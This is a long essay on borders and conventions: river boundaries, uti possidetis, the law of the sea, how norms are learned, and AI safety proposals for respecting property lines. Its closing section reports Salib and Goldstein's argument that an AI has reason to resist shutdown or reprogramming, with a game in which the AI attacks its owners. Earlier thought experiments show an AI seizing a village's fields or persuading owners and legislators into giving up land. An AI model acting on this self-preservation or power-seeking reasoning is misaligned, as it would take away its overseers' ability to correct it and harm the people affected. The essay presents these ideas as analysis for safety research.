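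Evidence from Europe is similar. In *Geography and State Fragmentation* (2020), Kitamura and Lagerlöf mapped borders in and around Europe from 1500 to the present and found that they tend to be in rugged and mountainous terrain, by rivers and where it rains a lot. In *Cities, Conflict, and Corridors* (2021), they suggest that geography affects how far apart two capitals are for military purposes. Battles tended to take place near the shortest route between the capitals of the states at war, except where seas, mountains or marshes interrupted it.

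A landscape feature may not have to be much of an obstacle to attract a border. Weese (2016), in *European Political Boundaries as the Outcome of a Self-Organizing Process*, calculated borders for Europe from a simple model in which larger states are more efficient but have to govern more varied territory. In the model, the "natural borders" that steered states into particular arrangements didn't need to be especially extreme. Two wasps can similarly accept a twig as the edge of their territories. In both cases, a learner couldn't identify the borders from the landscape alone, because many similar features aren't borders, including most of Europe's modest hills and rivers.

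### When the river moves

Two countries that agree on a river as their border still need a rule for what happens when the river moves. Curzon complained that large shifts in the Helmand, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan, had required two boundary commissions in thirty years.

The best-known case is the Chamizal, a tract of about 600 acres between El Paso, Texas, and Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. In 1848 the United States and Mexico made the Rio Grande their border there. Over the following decades the river moved south, partly by slowly wearing away the Mexican bank and partly in floods, especially in 1864. Land that had been south of the river was then north of it.

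In 1884 the two governments agreed that the border would move with the river if the river shifted slowly, but would stay in the old bed if the river suddenly cut a new one. Two stretches of river could therefore look alike today, yet the border could follow the river in one and the old bed in the other, because the first stretch moved over fifty years and the second moved overnight.

The rule was also hard to apply. In 1911 an arbitration commission under a Canadian jurist decided that the river had moved gradually until 1864, but not in that year's flood. It divided the Chamizal along the river's 1864 bed. The United States rejected the decision, arguing in part that nobody could still find that bed.

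The dispute lasted until 1963, when the two governments agreed on a new line that gave Mexico a net 437 acres. More than 5,000 people on the American side had to leave their homes. The governments then put the river into a concrete channel along the new line. A learner could now find this part of the border by looking for the river, but only because engineers had moved it there.

### Lines that new states inherit

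When an empire breaks up, the new states may have no treaty defining the borders between them. Under the principle of uti possidetis, Latin for "as you possess", they keep the administrative lines that existed at independence. The Spanish American republics adopted the principle in the nineteenth century, and most African states made a similar commitment in 1964. The International Court of Justice treated it as a general principle in 1986, when it decided a dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. In the early 1990s, an arbitration commission applied it to the republics of the former Yugoslavia.

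The old lines often had purposes unrelated to separating countries. Alesina and colleagues give the example of the Kakwa, who live on both sides of the border between Uganda and what was then Sudan. The British originally drew that line as a quarantine boundary against sleeping sickness. It remained an international border long after people had forgotten the reason for it.

The argument for keeping inherited borders is that questioning one would call all of them into question, and neighbouring states might then fight over them. Alesina and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, that the new rulers of African states benefited most from the existing system. Both explanations could be true, and in either case the principle gives the inherited border priority whether or not it suits the people who live along it.

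It also makes the border depend on records. When the International Court of Justice decided a border dispute between El Salvador and Honduras in 1992, it had little direct evidence of where the Spanish provincial boundaries had been. The judges had to work partly from old grants of common land to Indigenous communities, records that a survey of the mountains could not have replaced.

### Twelve nautical miles

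States draw a legal border through the sea, Curzon's favourite natural frontier, at a set distance from the coast rather than at any change in the water. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state may claim a territorial sea up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) wide, normally measured from the low-water line.

Many states used to claim three nautical miles of sea, which people often explained as the range of a cannon on the shore. Cannon range would have given the limit a causal basis, because a ship outside it was safe from the guns. But other countries claimed four or six miles, and the three-mile limit survived long after guns could fire much further. States negotiated the 12-mile limit.

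A learner that knows the 12-nautical-mile limit for territorial seas can calculate most of the boundary from a chart of the coast. It needs another rule where two countries' coasts are less than 24 nautical miles apart. Neither country may extend its territorial sea past the line midway between them, unless they agree otherwise or there are special circumstances. The Strait of Dover is about 18 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, so the midway line gives Britain and France about nine each.

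Crossing the 12-mile limit of a state's territorial sea isn't always a violation. Foreign ships may generally pass through as long as they do so peacefully and without delay. Up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, a state can claim control of the fishing but can't keep ships away. An AI that treated the 12-mile limit as a barrier to all foreign ships would stop those with a right to pass and ignore foreign trawlers fishing without permission 50 miles out.

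### Whose law applies

Territory is the area that belongs to a state, while jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules, judge people under them and enforce them. They mostly go together, but a state can have territory in which it exercises little jurisdiction. Curzon said that British India had three frontiers. The first enclosed the land Britain administered, the second marked the limit of its protection, and the third was the far border of Afghanistan, which served as a buffer. Britain exercised no jurisdiction over many of the tribes living between the first two frontiers, and had never entered the land of some of them, but it insisted that no other power could interfere there.

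The ground under an embassy remains part of the host country, but the host's police may not enter without permission.

Jurisdiction can also reach beyond a state's territory. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish people died. When the *Lotus* arrived in Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected, but the Permanent Court of International Justice held, on the president's deciding vote after the judges split evenly, that Turkey had not broken international law. France could have prosecuted the officer as well. Later treaties changed the rule for collisions, but the wider idea that two states can have authority over the same event has lasted.

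States now commonly apply their laws to business conduct outside their borders. Suppose two companies in Singapore secretly agree to fix the price of a chemical, and their customers in the United States and Germany pay too much. Singapore can apply its law because the companies made the agreement there. American and European authorities also claim jurisdiction over agreements made abroad if the effects on their own markets are serious enough. The EU's data protection law can also apply to a company with no office in Europe if it sells to people there or monitors their behaviour there.

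None of this allows American police to search an office in Singapore without Singapore's consent. Enforcement mostly stops at the border, so a learner could discover a lot about territory by watching where each country's police operate, but not which countries' rules apply to a particular agreement. An AI that looked for the one state whose boundary contained the agreement would find Singapore, and might comply with its law while breaking American and European law.

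### If everyone forgot the borders

Suppose everybody forgot every border, and all maps, treaties and boundary posts vanished. People would still want courts, roads and protection from attack. These are easier to provide across a continuous area than to households scattered among those of other groups, so governments with territories would probably come back. The concept of a territory would also be useful to any learner predicting which army would respond to an attack on a town.

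It is less clear that the territories would have exact edges. Curzon thought that marking a frontier on the ground was essentially a modern practice. Until after the middle of the nineteenth century, China and Korea kept an empty strip of over 5,000 square miles between them, and anyone who settled there faced the death penalty. For sixty years, the border between Turkey and Persia was known only to lie somewhere in a belt 20 to 40 miles wide. Curzon attributed this partly to the "oriental mind" and, more plausibly, to each side's hope of gaining more by leaving the matter open. Paine and colleagues likewise describe the edges of precolonial African states as more often zones than lines. So the idea of a state's territory looks more convergent than the idea of a line around it.

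Some of the new borders would run roughly where the old ones did, because large lakes and high mountains would still be difficult to cross with an army and easy to name in a treaty. New governments would have no particular reason to choose the 49th parallel again, which the border between Canada and the United States follows between the Rocky Mountains and the Lake of the Woods. They might well put a border somewhere in the Pyrenees, but they would be very unlikely to leave a Spanish town on the French side again.

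## How conventions exist and how an outsider can learn them

The town of Llívia is Spanish because officials on both sides of the border, and the people who live there, treat it as part of Spain and expect one another to keep doing so. No physical feature of the land makes it Spanish. Philosophers call this an institutional fact, meaning one that depends on collective acceptance or practice. They disagree about what the acceptance consists of, and the answer affects what an outsider would have to observe to find the boundary.

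### What counts as a border

A knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, but people can buy bread with a banknote only because they accept that it has the status of money. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle calls the banknote's function a status function and gives the general formula "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a row of stones counts as the border in dealings between two countries.

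People can apply the formula to its own results. Certain noises count as an English sentence, saying the sentence counts as making a promise, the right kind of promise counts as a contract, and the right kind of contract counts as getting married. An institutional fact can therefore be several steps away from anything physical. Sometimes there is no X at all. Searle points out that a company isn't a building or a group of people that somebody has declared to be one, and that most money is only a record on a bank's computers. Similarly, nothing in the water 12 miles out counts as the edge of a territorial sea.

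Searle thinks status functions always bring what he calls deontic powers, which include rights, duties and permissions. These give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want.

Smit and Buekens (2023) explain that, on this view, anyone studying borders has to identify them in the same way as the society that has them. An outsider would then need that society's concept of a border to find one.

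### Conventions without agreements

The philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account requires less of the outsider. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the standard view in philosophy. The paper discusses how similar patterns help a person coordinate with their past and future selves.

Lewis studied coordination problems, in which people need their actions to fit together and can achieve this in more than one way. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, but either side will do. A convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves such a problem. Nearly everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. People would also have conformed to at least one other regularity if they had expected others to follow that one instead. All this is common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, knows that everybody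 else knows it, and so on.

This account of convention doesn't require any agreement, which is an advantage because people need a language to make an agreement, and language seems to depend on conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who fall into the same rhythm without promising each other to do so.

### The Nuer, the Dinka and the dry river

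In *A Unified Social Ontology*, Guala and Hindriks (2014) try to combine Searle's view of institutions as rules with Lewis's view of conventions as regularities in behavior. In their made-up example, two herding peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka, settle on opposite sides of the river Sobat. Cattle are hard to move across the water, so the Nuer graze the north side and the Dinka the south. The river later dries up, leaving a strip of sand that cattle can easily cross. The herders could now fight over the pastures, but they keep to their old sides and treat the sand as a border.

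The river originally gave the boundary a causal basis, but the strip of sand keeps nobody out. Searle describes a similar case in which a wall decays until it is only a symbol of a barrier.

Each tribe can graze its cattle on a given pasture or stay off it. The game is similar to the butterflies' contest over a patch of sunlight. The table lists the Nuer's payoff first and the Dinka's second.

| | Dinka graze | Dinka stay off |
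|---|---|---|
| Nuer graze | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Nuer stay off | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each tribe privately tosses a coin to decide whether to graze. All four outcomes are equally likely, so each tribe averages (0 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1, no more than it would get by never grazing contested land. Now suppose both tribes watch a single coin, and the Nuer graze if it lands heads and the Dinka if it lands tails. The tribes never fight or waste a pasture, so each averages (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5.

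Following the public coin is a correlated equilibrium, as the Bourgeois strategy is in the animals' game.

The river bed can replace the coin. If half of the contested pastures lie on each side of it and each tribe grazes only its own side, each gets 1.5 on average. A Dinka herder who grazed everywhere would average 1, because he would get 2 in the south but 0 in the north, where he would have to fight. He would also average 1 if he grazed nowhere, and 0.5 if he grazed only in the north. He therefore has a reason to respect the border even if he cares nothing for the Nuer.

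Other signals would work too, such as the weather or the day of the week, which Guala and Hindriks mention. If the Nuer grazed on sunny days and the Dinka on cloudy ones, and half the days were sunny, each tribe would again average 1.5. If two thirds were sunny, the Nuer would average about 1.67 and the Dinka 1.33. The Dinka might complain, but a Dinka herder who grazed on a sunny day would still get 0 instead of 1. The elders of both tribes could also meet in the middle of the plain and announce that the Nuer will graze north of that point and the Dinka south of it.

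The theory doesn't explain why the tribes use the river instead of the weather. Guala and Hindriks say the river stands out because it already divided the herds, but they accept that explaining what stands out to people is a job for history, psychology and biology.

They then show how to get from this pattern of behaviour to Searle's formula. They invent the word property*, with an asterisk to mark that it means much less than real property, and use it to split the Nuer's side of the arrangement into two rules:

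- a base rule, that land north of the river bed is the Nuer's property*;
- a status rule, that only the Nuer graze land that is the Nuer's property*.

Together these amount to "X counts as Y", with the meaning of Y filled in. But the herders kept to their own sides before anyone had a word for it, so Guala and Hindriks conclude that the word saves effort but doesn't create the institution. The institution of driving on the left has no special name, probably because one rule describes nearly all of it.

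For a boundary, the base rule sets where the line is, and the status rule sets what the line forbids. An outsider has to learn both, and could get one right and the other wrong.

Hindriks and Guala (2014), in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, call their view "rules in equilibrium". An institution is a correlated equilibrium that the people in it can also represent to themselves as a rule. They add the second condition to exclude animals such as the speckled wood butterfly. Later studies cast doubt on that example, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. An animal with an inherited response to one signal can't switch to another, whereas the herders could switch from the river bed to a row of posts. Sugden, in *On 'common-sense ontology'*, replies that Lewis's approach already explains many regularities among people and animals, whether or not the explanations match what we ordinarily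 call an institution. Sugden's point seems right for an outsider trying to find boundaries, because the outsider can learn a regularity before deciding whether to call it an institution.

### Whether incentives can explain obligation

Searle objects that equilibria leave out obligation. The Nuer's strategy is to graze land in the north, but owners have a right to use their land and may leave it empty. Searle thinks no list of instructions about what to do adds up to a right. He also contrasts driving with promising. Ignoring the police, an American drives on the right because other people do, but somebody who has promised to return a cow ought to return it even if most people break their promises.

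Guala and Hindriks agree that real property involves permission, and that the Nuer could let the grass grow or rent the land to an oil company. They restate the rule so that the Nuer may graze in the north and the Dinka may not. A permission is the absence of a prohibition, so only the prohibition needs explaining. They represent it as an amount, δ, subtracted from the payoff of a person who breaks the rule.

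This loss matters most where people are tempted to cheat. Suppose each tribe can respect the other's herd or raid it. If both respect, each gets 2, and if both raid, each gets 1. If only one raids, it gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Each tribe does better by raiding, whatever the other does, so no signal can help. Now suppose a tribe that raids a peaceful neighbour loses δ. If δ is 1, the raider gets 2, which is no more than it would get by respecting. If δ is 3, the raider gets 0, so peace is stable, although mutual raiding is stable too.

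In *The Normativity of Institutions*, Guala (2015) leaves open where the penalty for breaking a rule comes from. When you tell a driver that he ought to slow down, you might mean that the police will fine him, that you will be angry, that he will feel guilty if he hurts someone, or that God will punish him. In *Understanding institutions*, Hindriks and Guala (2015) reply to Searle and other critics that a theory of institutions should be compatible with different theories of what makes a rule binding.

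This reply describes how obligations affect behaviour but doesn't explain what they are, so Searle's question is still open. An outsider that only wants to predict behaviour can mostly manage without the answer, but it would make mistakes if it treated every penalty as a fee. Suppose the Dinka take a calf from any Nuer herder who grazes in the south. A rich herder might decide that the grass is worth a calf and come back every week. An outsider could detect the obligation from how the Dinka respond as he keeps paying, because they will be glad to see him if the calf is a fee, but if it is a punishment, they will get angrier each time and eventually do something worse.

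Guala also argues that an institution can exist without the agreement of the people in it. Under apartheid, Nelson Mandela worked at a law firm where black lawyers were expected not to drink from the white employees' cups. Black South Africans mostly conformed to such rules because they feared punishment, and it would be bizarre to say that they had agreed to them. Searle later replaced collective acceptance in his account with collective recognition, which people can give to an institution they think is bad. An outsider could have learned the boundary around those cups by watching the staff at tea, but this would not have shown that the boundary deserved respect.

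### Arbitrary beforehand, real afterwards

Many different rules would be stable, so nobody can work out in advance which one the tribes will settle on. Once they have settled, the rule is a fact about the valley that an observer can use. Suppose the tribes have divided 100 contested pastures between them. If, as far as the observer knows, each pasture is equally likely to have gone to either tribe, independently of the others, the observer has 100 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knows the river bed rule has none, because that one short rule determines which tribe has each pasture.

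A conventional boundary is still real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers would deny that claims about property rights can be true or false, even if those rights are due largely to convention. If you own your house partly because of a convention, you still own it. The convention could have been different, but ignoring a convention has consequences. For example, a visitor who ignored the valley's convention would soon lose a calf.

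An observer who sees only the terrain can't learn the rule, just as it couldn't find the line between the two farmers' fields. It might guess that the dry river bed is a border, but the valley may contain a dozen other dry channels that aren't borders. If the tribes had divided the grazing by days of the week, the terrain would show no trace of the rule.

### Compliance, sanctions, statements and records

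For someone who can watch the society, the most common evidence of a convention is compliance, but it is weak evidence unless the people who comply are giving something up. If the grass in the north is poor, Dinka herders would stay away even without a rule.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built learning agents that reason in this way. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of norms and that most of them obey these norms while pursuing their own desires, but it doesn't know what the norms are. It starts with possible rules that require or prohibit actions, and revises how likely it thinks each one is as it sees others comply or not. In simulations with several agents, a newcomer could infer an existing group's norms from its behaviour, and groups whose members began with different beliefs about the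 norms could converge on a shared set.

As an invented example, suppose a newcomer to the valley thinks there is a 10% chance of a rule that keeps Dinka cattle out of the north. Because the northern grass is better, a Dinka herder would stay in the south only half the time without a rule, but 95% of the time with one. Each time she sees a herder stay in the south, she multiplies her odds that the rule exists by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. After ten such sightings, her confidence has risen to nearly 99%. If the northern grass were so poor that herders would stay in the south 95% of the time even without a rule, the same ten sightings would leave her confidence at 10%.

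Now she sees one herder cross. A crossing is ten times as likely if there is no rule, so her confidence falls to about 87%. Then the Nuer take one of his calves. If they would take a calf after 80% of crossings with a rule and 5% without one, her confidence rises to about 99%, slightly higher than before he crossed. A violation that people punish can therefore strengthen the evidence for a rule.

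Assuming that a group shares norms speeds up learning but can mislead. If everybody in the valley rests at noon because of the heat, a newcomer might mistake this for a duty, since resting means giving up grazing time. She could check by seeing whether anyone objects when a herder keeps working.

Statements and records are quicker to learn from than behaviour, and they are often the only evidence of rights that people rarely use. But they can differ from practice. Hindriks and Guala describe American highways where the official limit is 65 miles per hour but many cars travel at 65 to 75. The police ignore small violations, and a naïve observer of the traffic would conclude that the limit was about 75. In 2010, ten French ministers proposed repealing a law from 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers. Nobody had tried to enforce the law for a long time.

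An observer who relied only on legal records would be wrong about who wears trousers in France, and one who only watched traffic would be wrong about whether a judge could punish somebody for driving at 70. Hodgson (2015) argues in *On defining institutions* that institutions should be defined by their rules, not by the resulting behaviour. A learner is safer keeping track of both and noticing where they differ.

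Many of the rules an outsider needs to learn may never have been put into words. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) notes that people follow many rules mostly without noticing them, regarding them as just the way things are done. Courts enforce some rules, while others depend on criticism, exclusion or a person's own conscience. The paper concludes that AI agents will often have to learn how rules work in practice, because their developers can't supply every rule in advance.

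### Firewood north of the river

Even perfect records of compliance may not show what the rule is. Suppose an observer has watched the valley for 20 years. The Nuer have used all the northern pastures every year, and no Dinka herder has grazed cattle there. No Dinka has gone north for anything else either, because the south has had plenty of wood and clay. At least three rules fit everything the observer has seen:

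1. The Dinka may not graze cattle north of the river bed.
2. The Dinka may not use land north of the river bed for anything.
3. The Dinka may not graze cattle on land that the Nuer are using that year.

Then the south runs short of firewood, and the Nuer leave one northern pasture empty to let the grass recover. The rules differ on what the Dinka may do.

| New case | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
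| A Dinka woman gathers firewood in the north | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A Dinka herder grazes the empty northern pasture | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

If all three rules make the past behaviour equally likely, observing it doesn't change their relative probabilities, whether the record covers 20 years or 2,000. The observer can prefer the simplest rule, or the one most common in other societies, but then its answer comes from that preference and not from what it observed in the valley.

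Rules 1 and 2 both put the boundary at the river bed and differ only in what it stops. An observer who can't tell which one holds knows where the boundary is but not what the status rule covers. Under rule 3, the Dinka have to keep their cattle off whatever land the Nuer are using. So far that has been the whole of the north, but the river bed itself isn't a boundary under this rule.

If the woman gathers firewood and the Nuer shout at her, rule 2 becomes more likely, although they may be angry because she cut a particular tree. The observer could ask an elder, but the answer "the north is ours" wouldn't settle whether the Dinka may gather firewood there or graze a pasture the Nuer have left empty. The observer would learn more by asking about each case.

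The elder might also have no answer. If nobody has ever wanted northern firewood, the tribes may have no expectations about it, and so no rule yet for the observer to discover. The first few cases may decide what the rule will be. Similarly, nobody in 1850 could have found out how high above a farm an aeroplane had to fly.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

In these examples, the boundary at least gives the tribes a way to avoid fighting. Some rules have no apparent use, and an outsider that looked only for useful rules would miss them.

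Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied this with programs that learned by trial and error to gather berries in a simulated world. Some berries were poisonous, but the harm came later, so agents struggled to learn which berry had caused it. Agents did better when eating the poisonous berries was taboo and other agents punished it, because a punishment is easier to connect with what the agent has just done.

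The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents in these groups learned to punish violations and obey taboos faster and more stably, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. The benefit came from how the group learned, since avoiding that berry didn't improve anyone's health.

An observer that analysed the harmless berry would find no reason to avoid it, just as an observer that analysed the Sobat valley's soil would find no reason to stop at the sand. But the taboo was easy to discover by watching which agents got punished. The experiment shows that arbitrary rules can be learnable and useful for simple agents in a small simulated world. It does not show that most human rules that seem pointless have a hidden use.

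*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* argues that silly rules might help groups by giving people frequent chances to find out whether their neighbours enforce rules. In its formal model, groups with more silly rules achieve higher payoffs if those rules are no burden to follow.

Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that the Nuer enforce their rules or that they don't. If they do, each violation draws a rebuke 80% of the time, and if they don't, only 10% of the time. After she sees two violations that nobody rebukes, her estimate of the chance that they enforce their rules falls from 50% to about 5%. If the only rule was against raiding, and someone broke it once a decade, seeing two violations would take her about 20 years. Adding a rule against whistling near the river bed, which somebody broke every week, would shorten this to two weeks. This assumes that people who enforce trivial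 rules also enforce serious ones, which isn't always true.

### How minorities overturn conventions

An outsider that has learned a convention correctly can still be wrong later, because conventions change. Researchers often use the naming game to study this change. Players meet in pairs, and each tries to say the same name as the other, using past meetings to guess what the next partner will say. In laboratory experiments, people have settled on a shared name without anyone organising it.

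In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used this game to study populations of language models. Shared conventions arose among the models too, and a committed minority could overturn them by always using an alternative name.

The paper also reviews earlier estimates of how large such a minority has to be. Controlled experiments with people support a threshold of about 25% of the group. Some studies of gender conventions in corporate leadership suggest 30 to 40%. Other studies have found that minorities as small as 0.3% can trigger substantial linguistic and social changes.

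A simple calculation shows how a committed minority can change a convention. Suppose that in a large population, some people always use a new name, while everyone else starts with the old name and then uses whichever they heard more often in their last five meetings. If 10% of the population is committed to the new name, only about 1% of the others will hear it at least three times, and its share levels off at about 11%. If 25% is committed, about 10% of the others switch at first, which raises the new name's share to 33%. About 20% of the others then use it, which raises its share to 40%, and the share keeps growing until everyone uses the new name.

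The threshold depends heavily on how much people remember. If people copied the last person they met, any committed minority would eventually win as long as nobody was equally committed to the old name, though a minority of 0.3% would take about 230 rounds of meetings to convert half the population. Real cases of very small minorities succeeding probably have other causes too, such as publicity or government support.

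Moving a boundary should be harder than changing a name. Players in the naming game lose nothing if the name changes, but if the Nuer's border moved south, the Dinka would lose grass and have a reason to resist. Still, neighbours might accept a small shift if none of them lost enough to object. If a quarter of the tractors on a plain ran on software that turned a metre past the old property lines, the other farmers might gradually start turning there too. An AI that learned the lines by watching the fields would then learn the new ones.

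## What a safety proposal must add for conventional boundaries

Knowing every property line on the plain, whether from the tractors or from the land registry, wouldn't give an AI a reason to respect them. A safety proposal that covers conventional boundaries therefore needs to give the AI that motive. It also needs a way to choose between versions of a boundary when people disagree about it or move it.

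A safety proposal could respond in at least five ways. The AI could protect only bodies and minds, follow the law, learn norms from what people do, ask permission, or own property itself, so that it would lose something if the conventions collapsed. A workable plan would probably combine several of these, because they fail in different situations.

### Protecting only bodies and minds

The simplest option is to leave conventional boundaries out. Developers forbid the AI to injure anyone or tamper with anyone's brain, and tell it nothing about property lines, companies or national borders. The AI can locate a person's skin without a registry or court, so this option works best in an emergency, when institutions have collapsed or nobody trusts them.

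Suppose 1,000 people live on the food from 500 hectares around their village. One night, while everyone is asleep at home, an AI puts a high fence around the fields and covers them with solar panels. The village has enough food for three months. After that, people begin to starve, although the AI has not pushed anyone, poisoned anything or crossed the boundary of anyone's body.

Developers who hope to leave ownership out of an AI's rules could add a rule against causing deaths, but the AI would then need to know what counts as causing one. Suppose it fences off the fields that feed a village, and the villagers starve. If the villagers owned the fields, the AI killed them by taking their land. If the AI owned the fields and had been feeding the villagers for free, it stopped helping them, which many people would judge differently. The physical events are the same in both cases, so the AI can't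 distinguish taking from declining to give without knowing who owned the land.

Forbidding all harm doesn't avoid the problem. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, points out that every action influences many later events, some of them harmful, so it isn't clear that an AI under such a rule could do anything. He asks only that a safe AI not "unduly" harm people, and leaves that term for engineers, regulators and ethicists to define. He also argues that an AI governed by a standard theory of moral duties need not be especially safe, even though many of these theories include strong principles against harm.

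davidad's remedy was to add a few positive goals, such as providing food and water. The AI could then keep the fields and deliver 2,000 calories a day to each villager. Everyone would survive, but they would depend on the AI for every meal, which would make it much harder for them to object to anything else it did.

### Following the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the people they work for order them to. The agents would otherwise stay loyal to those people.

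Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can already reason about statutes and judgments with some reliability, and future agents should be able to track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. This approach suits conventional boundaries well, because documents record the mortgage, the mineral rights and the separate hotel company, which an observer couldn't find by watching. The law also provides ways to change a boundary, such as a sale or a court order, so the AI wouldn't have to treat today's boundaries as permanent.

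O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to values that developers choose because they think that, in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. People also agree more about where to look for law than for ethics, and courts can settle disputes about what the law means.

An AI that can read the law may not obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues want obedience to be one of the agent's "basic drives", but they accept that current training methods can't guarantee this. Their proposal gives developers a target, but reaching it depends on progress in the rest of alignment research.

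The target is also unclear in places. An AI that relied on its own reading of the law might reach conclusions that no lawyer shares, such as that a mistake in an 1850 survey invalidates every land title in a county. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the AI to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude the AI's own influence over the court, since an AI that could bribe the judge or hide the evidence might correctly predict that it would win. Some questions, especially about what governments may do, are also unlikely to reach a court.

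Even a clear text can be read as putting a boundary in two places. Suppose a deed describes the edge of a garden as "the hedge", and a later owner replants the hedge two metres further east. A textualist, who goes by the wording, might put the line at the new hedge, while a purposivist, who goes by the text's purpose, would probably leave it where the old hedge stood. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether an AI should be a textualist or a purposivist. They also note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Likewise, most neighbours would rather a child fetched her ball from their lawn than waited for written permission.

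Some laws are unjust. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats obeying the law as a minimum standard for AI systems and warns that strict compliance may sometimes do harm. A minimum standard helps when the law permits too much, but not when the law requires something wrong. From 1936, South African law set aside only about 13% of the country's land for Black South Africans, who were most of the population. An AI that enforced those boundaries would have helped evict families from farms they had worked for generations.

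The law also changes, and AI systems may help to change it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) discusses AI agents that produce and enforce law as well as obey it. An AI that wanted the village's fields might not need to break any law if it could first persuade the legislature to declare them vacant. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that if every law-following agent accepted the ruling of a single district judge, one mistaken judgment could change the behaviour of all of them at once. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

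All of this assumes a single legal system. Where two states claim the same land, an AI that obeys both gives each a veto over what it does there, and an AI that obeys only one accepts that state's view of the border.

### Learning from practice

No statute requires visitors to ask before they use a Ju/'hoansi waterhole, but an AI could learn to ask by observing what people do and what they object to. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes norms in a way that suits this approach. It defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and sanctions as signals that encourage or discourage a change in how someone in a particular role behaves. A convention's scope can range from a pair of friends to global culture.

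Practice is the best guide to a boundary where the written rules are missing, out of date or too crude. Suppose two brothers have shared a shed for thirty years, although the deeds give it to the elder. A robot gardener that knew only the deeds might lock the younger brother out, while one that had learned the family's habits would leave the shed unlocked.

But conventions can overlap in scope. If the elder brother goes bankrupt, his bank won't honor what the two of them were used to. Somebody has to decide whether the family's precedent or the bank's should prevail, because closer observation won't settle it.

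Learning from sanctions also favours whoever can punish hardest. If a landlord's guards beat villagers who graze their cows on a common, and the villagers can only complain, soon only the landlord's cows will graze there. An AI that judged by behaviour would conclude that the landlord owned the common.

An AI in wide use would also help set the precedents it learned from. Suppose people cross a field 1,000 times a year and an AI's delivery robots cross it 9,000 times. If the AI learned by counting crossings, it would conclude that the field was open to everybody, mostly because of its own robots. Its developers could tell it to ignore those robots, but they would find it harder to correct for people who started using the path because the robots did, or for an owner who gave up objecting.

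### Asking permission

A rule that only protected boundaries would stop people from doing things they want to do. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. An overzealous protector would see a blade about to puncture the patient's skin and stop the operation, and neither the patient nor the surgeon could prevent this.

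davidad's example was meant to explain what Critch hopes to get from "boundary protocols". As Lakin summarises the idea, an AI would find the right protocol and follow it, and all its cooperation with other agents would then be safe. davidad thinks this would be strictly better than his own plan if it worked, but he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

Part of the difficulty is that the existing definitions assume a single clock for the whole world, which davidad considers clearly inadequate. He would rather use a partial order, which records only which events causally precede others. A consent protocol needs at least this ordering, because permission that a patient gives after an operation doesn't make the operation acceptable.

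A protocol for surgery would also have to cover what the patient agreed to, whether she understood it, how she can change her mind, and who decides if she is unconscious. These are hard questions, but everybody knows whose consent the surgeon needs, because the patient's body is hers before anyone makes an agreement about it.

With a conventional boundary, an AI has to know who holds the relevant rights before it can ask for consent. To dig up a field, it might need permission from the tenant, the company that owns the land, the bank and the people who use the path. If it asked everyone who claims a right, a stranger with no connection to the field could block the work. To ask only the real holders, it must already have identified them from law or practice. Asking for consent is therefore a good way to change a boundary that people agree on, but a poor way to find one.

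A very persuasive AI could also get consent too easily. It might follow property law perfectly and still end up with all the land by talking the owners into signing contracts they didn't understand.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Asking permission, like following law or practice, doesn't give the AI its own motive to respect the boundary. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose to supply one by changing AI systems' incentives. They argue that AI systems as capable as humans should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies already do.

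The argument starts from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company has a strong reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI has a strong reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals if its owner shuts it down or reprograms it. Each side expects the other to act on these reasons, so each does better by striking first.

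This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players end up worse off when each follows their own best strategy. The payoffs below are invented, and the humans' payoff comes first.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both get 1 when they could have had 3.

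Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish the AI won't help, because it already expects its owner to turn it off. Promising not to turn it off won't help much either, because people couldn't credibly commit to that as AI systems became more powerful. A contract not to destroy each other would also fail, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue for the breach.

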